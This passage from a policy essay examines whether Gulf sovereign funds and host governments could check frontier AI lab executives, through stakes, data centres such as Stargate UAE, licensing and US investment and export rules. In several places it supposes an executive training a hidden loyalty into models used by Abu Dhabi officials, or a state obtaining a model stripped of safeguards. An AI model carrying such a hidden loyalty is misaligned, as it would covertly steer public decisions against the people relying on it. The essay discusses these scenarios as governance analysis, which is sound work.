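Mubadala bought its Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to CNBC, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers in that sale on national security grounds. Saudi money still entered frontier AI two years later, when Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, invested in xAI. SpaceX bought xAI shortly afterwards, and Humain received SpaceX shares in exchange for its stake.

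### OpenAI's data centre in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025 with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Khazna, a G42 company, is building the one-gigawatt site within a planned five-gigawatt campus, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). G42 pays for the project, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it (The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*). Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that Khazna has finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts and is starting to test them.

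A host government can shut down a data centre more easily than a private landlord can. If Emirati officials discovered that an OpenAI executive was using a model to read their messages, G42 could cut the power the same day, and the government could call it a security measure. OpenAI would have trouble persuading a local court to overrule the national security adviser.

But the executive's project could continue elsewhere. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to its finance chief. Even if it had since added only the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, that site would supply less than 10% of the total. The true share must be smaller, because OpenAI has also expanded in the United States. A shutdown would mostly interrupt service to customers in the region.

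A host government could also use its control of a data center to steal a company's model, since the machines that answer customers' requests need a copy of it. Encryption and tamper-resistant chips make theft harder, but few companies have had to rely on them against a government that owns the site. A state that set out to restrain an executive might therefore end up with the same dangerous model.

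War has made the site less dependable for both sides. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the UAE now plans to replace the single campus with smaller sites, some of them underground and protected by air defences. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. If it goes ahead, OpenAI will depend on the Emirati armed forces for protection, as well as on its landlord.

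G42 doesn't depend on OpenAI alone to fill the campus. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that by October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and AMD, among others. Having other tenants would make a threat to evict OpenAI more credible.

### When the backer is also a customer

Abu Dhabi and OpenAI signed four agreements on 2 November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Under one, OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against government rules, starting with food imports. Under another, Mubadala will use AI to find investments and assess their risks. A five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary will bring OpenAI's models to Emirati ministries, businesses and schools.

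Four days later, news broke that OpenAI had closed the first $11 billion of its new funding, with MGX among the investors. Neither side has linked the investment to the agreements. Still, a government that buys a lab's products and owns its shares can offer or withhold both purchases and investment, which gives it bargaining power that a venture firm lacks.

These agreements also give the lab some power over the government. If Mubadala's analysts come to rely on OpenAI's models, they will judge risks with tools made by a company in which Abu Dhabi has invested billions. An executive who had trained a hidden loyalty into those models could influence permits and investments without asking anyone. Abu Dhabi has taken some precautions: officials make the final decisions on permits, each check can be traced to the rule behind it, and the models run on chips inside the country. Running the models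 locally protects the government's data, but it would not expose a hidden loyalty.

### Licensing

A government can stop a lab from serving people in its territory without owning a stake in the lab or hosting its servers. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

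Italy got these changes quickly because they were easy for OpenAI to make and the authority had said clearly what it wanted. They were changes to a public product, whose faults regulators could see. An executive misusing an unreleased model would not need a sales licence, and could give up one country's customers if its regulator objected. Licensing would be a stronger check if many large countries acted together, or if countries required labs to prove that outsiders could inspect how the labs use models internally.

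### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In July 2025, WIRED published a message from Dario Amodei to Anthropic's staff about taking money from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that taking it would enrich dictators. "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. But he thought a business could hardly operate on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success".

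Amodei's main argument was that the Gulf states could supply $100 billion or more, and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier if it took none of this money while its competitors did. Anthropic's founders believe that a safety-minded company has to build leading models to influence how others build them, so falling behind would defeat their purpose. Amodei wanted the investors to have a purely financial stake. He was more worried about building large data centres in the region than about taking investment, because an authoritarian government would physically control the machines.

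Amodei also described how investors could gain influence without formal rights. A lab will hesitate to refuse requests from an investor who might join its next funding round, which gives that investor what he called soft power. He proposed that Anthropic take as much money as it could get without agreeing to anything else, and refuse any further demands.

Critics answer that taking the money undermines what Anthropic tells governments. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) contrasted the company's call for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states with its silence about Abu Dhabi's stake. He called Abu Dhabi a repressive monarchy and accused Anthropic of a double standard because its policy paper focused on China. Another objection is that a promise to hold firm depends on the chief executive who made it, and outsiders cannot check whether he has kept it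 because nobody publishes investors' requests.

Amodei's argument that Anthropic needed Gulf money was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Six weeks after WIRED published the memo, Anthropic announced a $13 billion round that included the Qatar Investment Authority. By the end of November 2026, the company had raised far more than that from the public, so it could refuse a Gulf fund's next offer without endangering its work. MGX still bought more shares in the listing.

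A refusal from the same investors would hurt OpenAI more. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* that in October 2026 MGX was discussing a group of Emirati funds that might together invest up to $10 billion. That maximum is half of the $20 billion OpenAI was later trying to raise. A state fund could also pay in tranches and attach conditions, as other backers have.

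### What the United States allows

US law discourages foreign states from acquiring the rights they would need to restrain a lab's leaders. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases that might threaten national security. It can demand changes to a deal, and the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell its stake.

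The committee can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control. In companies that deal in critical technology or hold sensitive data on large numbers of Americans, it can also review a small stake if the investor gets one of these:

- a seat on the board, or the right to observe its meetings or nominate a member
- access to important technical information that is not public
- a part in decisions about the technology or the data

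A small stake without such rights generally escapes review, so a fund that wants to invest quickly has good reason to stay passive. G42 did so when it invested in Cerebras, a US maker of AI chips. The companies notified the committee of a $335 million share purchase, then made the shares non-voting. Cerebras argued in its 2024 listing documents that the committee no longer had jurisdiction, and the committee cleared the investment the following year. In a harsher case, Bloomberg reported in 2023 that US officials had made a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco sell its shares in Rain, an AI chip start-up also backed by Sam Altman.

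The US government also controls the supply of chips. Nvidia needs a US licence to send its best processors to the Gulf, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of them. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase. American companies operating in the region can obtain their own licences. If the UAE seized OpenAI's machines, it could expect to receive no more chips for its other projects.

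These controls restrain the host more than the lab, and they leave much to the judgment of whoever is in office. An administration that wanted to protect a favoured executive could threaten to withhold chips from a host that confronted him. Abu Dhabi has built its own ties with the Trump family. In 2025, MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid with a digital currency issued by the family's company. The White House has denied that such business affects policy. The US government also used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, so a lab's leaders have reason to fear Washington more than any sovereign fund.

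### Would a state backer resist an executive?

Abu Dhabi would have a financial reason to oppose a bid for dominance. If its sovereign funds owned 1.5% of a lab and a successful bid added $2 trillion to the lab's value, as in the earlier invented example, they would gain $30 billion. The funds manage roughly $1.7 trillion, so a fall of less than 2% in their other investments would cancel that gain. A small country also has to worry that an executive who can break into any government's computers will target its government too.

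A state has intelligence services, so it may notice things a cloud company would miss. Reuters reported in 2019 that the UAE had employed former American spies to hack phones. But a government that learned of an executive's plan by spying might not warn the lab's board. It could get more by keeping the plan secret and asking the executive for favours, such as a version of the model without safeguards.

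An executive may also turn to a state because other investors are asking too many questions. A lead investor normally negotiates the price of a funding round, but in October 2026 OpenAI was presenting its $1.4 trillion valuation as fixed and had chosen no lead, as Stanciuc noted. The Emirati funds could have helped it avoid that negotiation, but MGX and SoftBank bought at $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Gulf money may still have helped Altman avoid other demands, since investors who had already pulled back could not make any.

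A sovereign fund seems more likely to help an executive avoid demanding investors than to make demands itself. It would probably resist a bid that threatened its own country, but ordinary safeguards such as an independent board matter less to it. An executive can also offer it technology that a pension fund has no use for. MGX's published comments fit this view. When it invested in Anthropic, MGX welcomed the company's spending on safety research but made no public demand about safety. Its directors' October review noted the labs' revenue growth.

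No sovereign fund is publicly known to have removed, chosen or restrained a frontier lab's chief executive. This is weak evidence that none has tried, because the funds' conversations are private and Gulf states have few journalists or courts that could expose them. There is some evidence that executives have looked to these funds for independence. Bloomberg reported that Altman was seeking billions of dollars from Middle Eastern funds for a separate chip company in the weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023.

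Uber is a closer precedent. In June 2016, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund invested $3.5 billion in the company, and the fund's head joined the board. Travis Kalanick gained his three extra board seats the same month, though the timing does not prove that the Saudis wanted him to have them. The investment made him less dependent on his earlier backers, and the fund was not among the five investors who later demanded his resignation.

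Norway's sovereign fund, which answers to an elected parliament, has openly opposed a chief executive. In June 2024, when it owned about 1% of Tesla, it voted against a $56 billion pay package for Elon Musk. Musk later turned down a dinner invitation from the fund's head, Nicolai Tangen, and complained in a text message that Tangen had refused him a favour. In November 2025 the fund voted against another package for Musk, which could be worth $1 trillion, but more than 75% of the votes cast were in favour.
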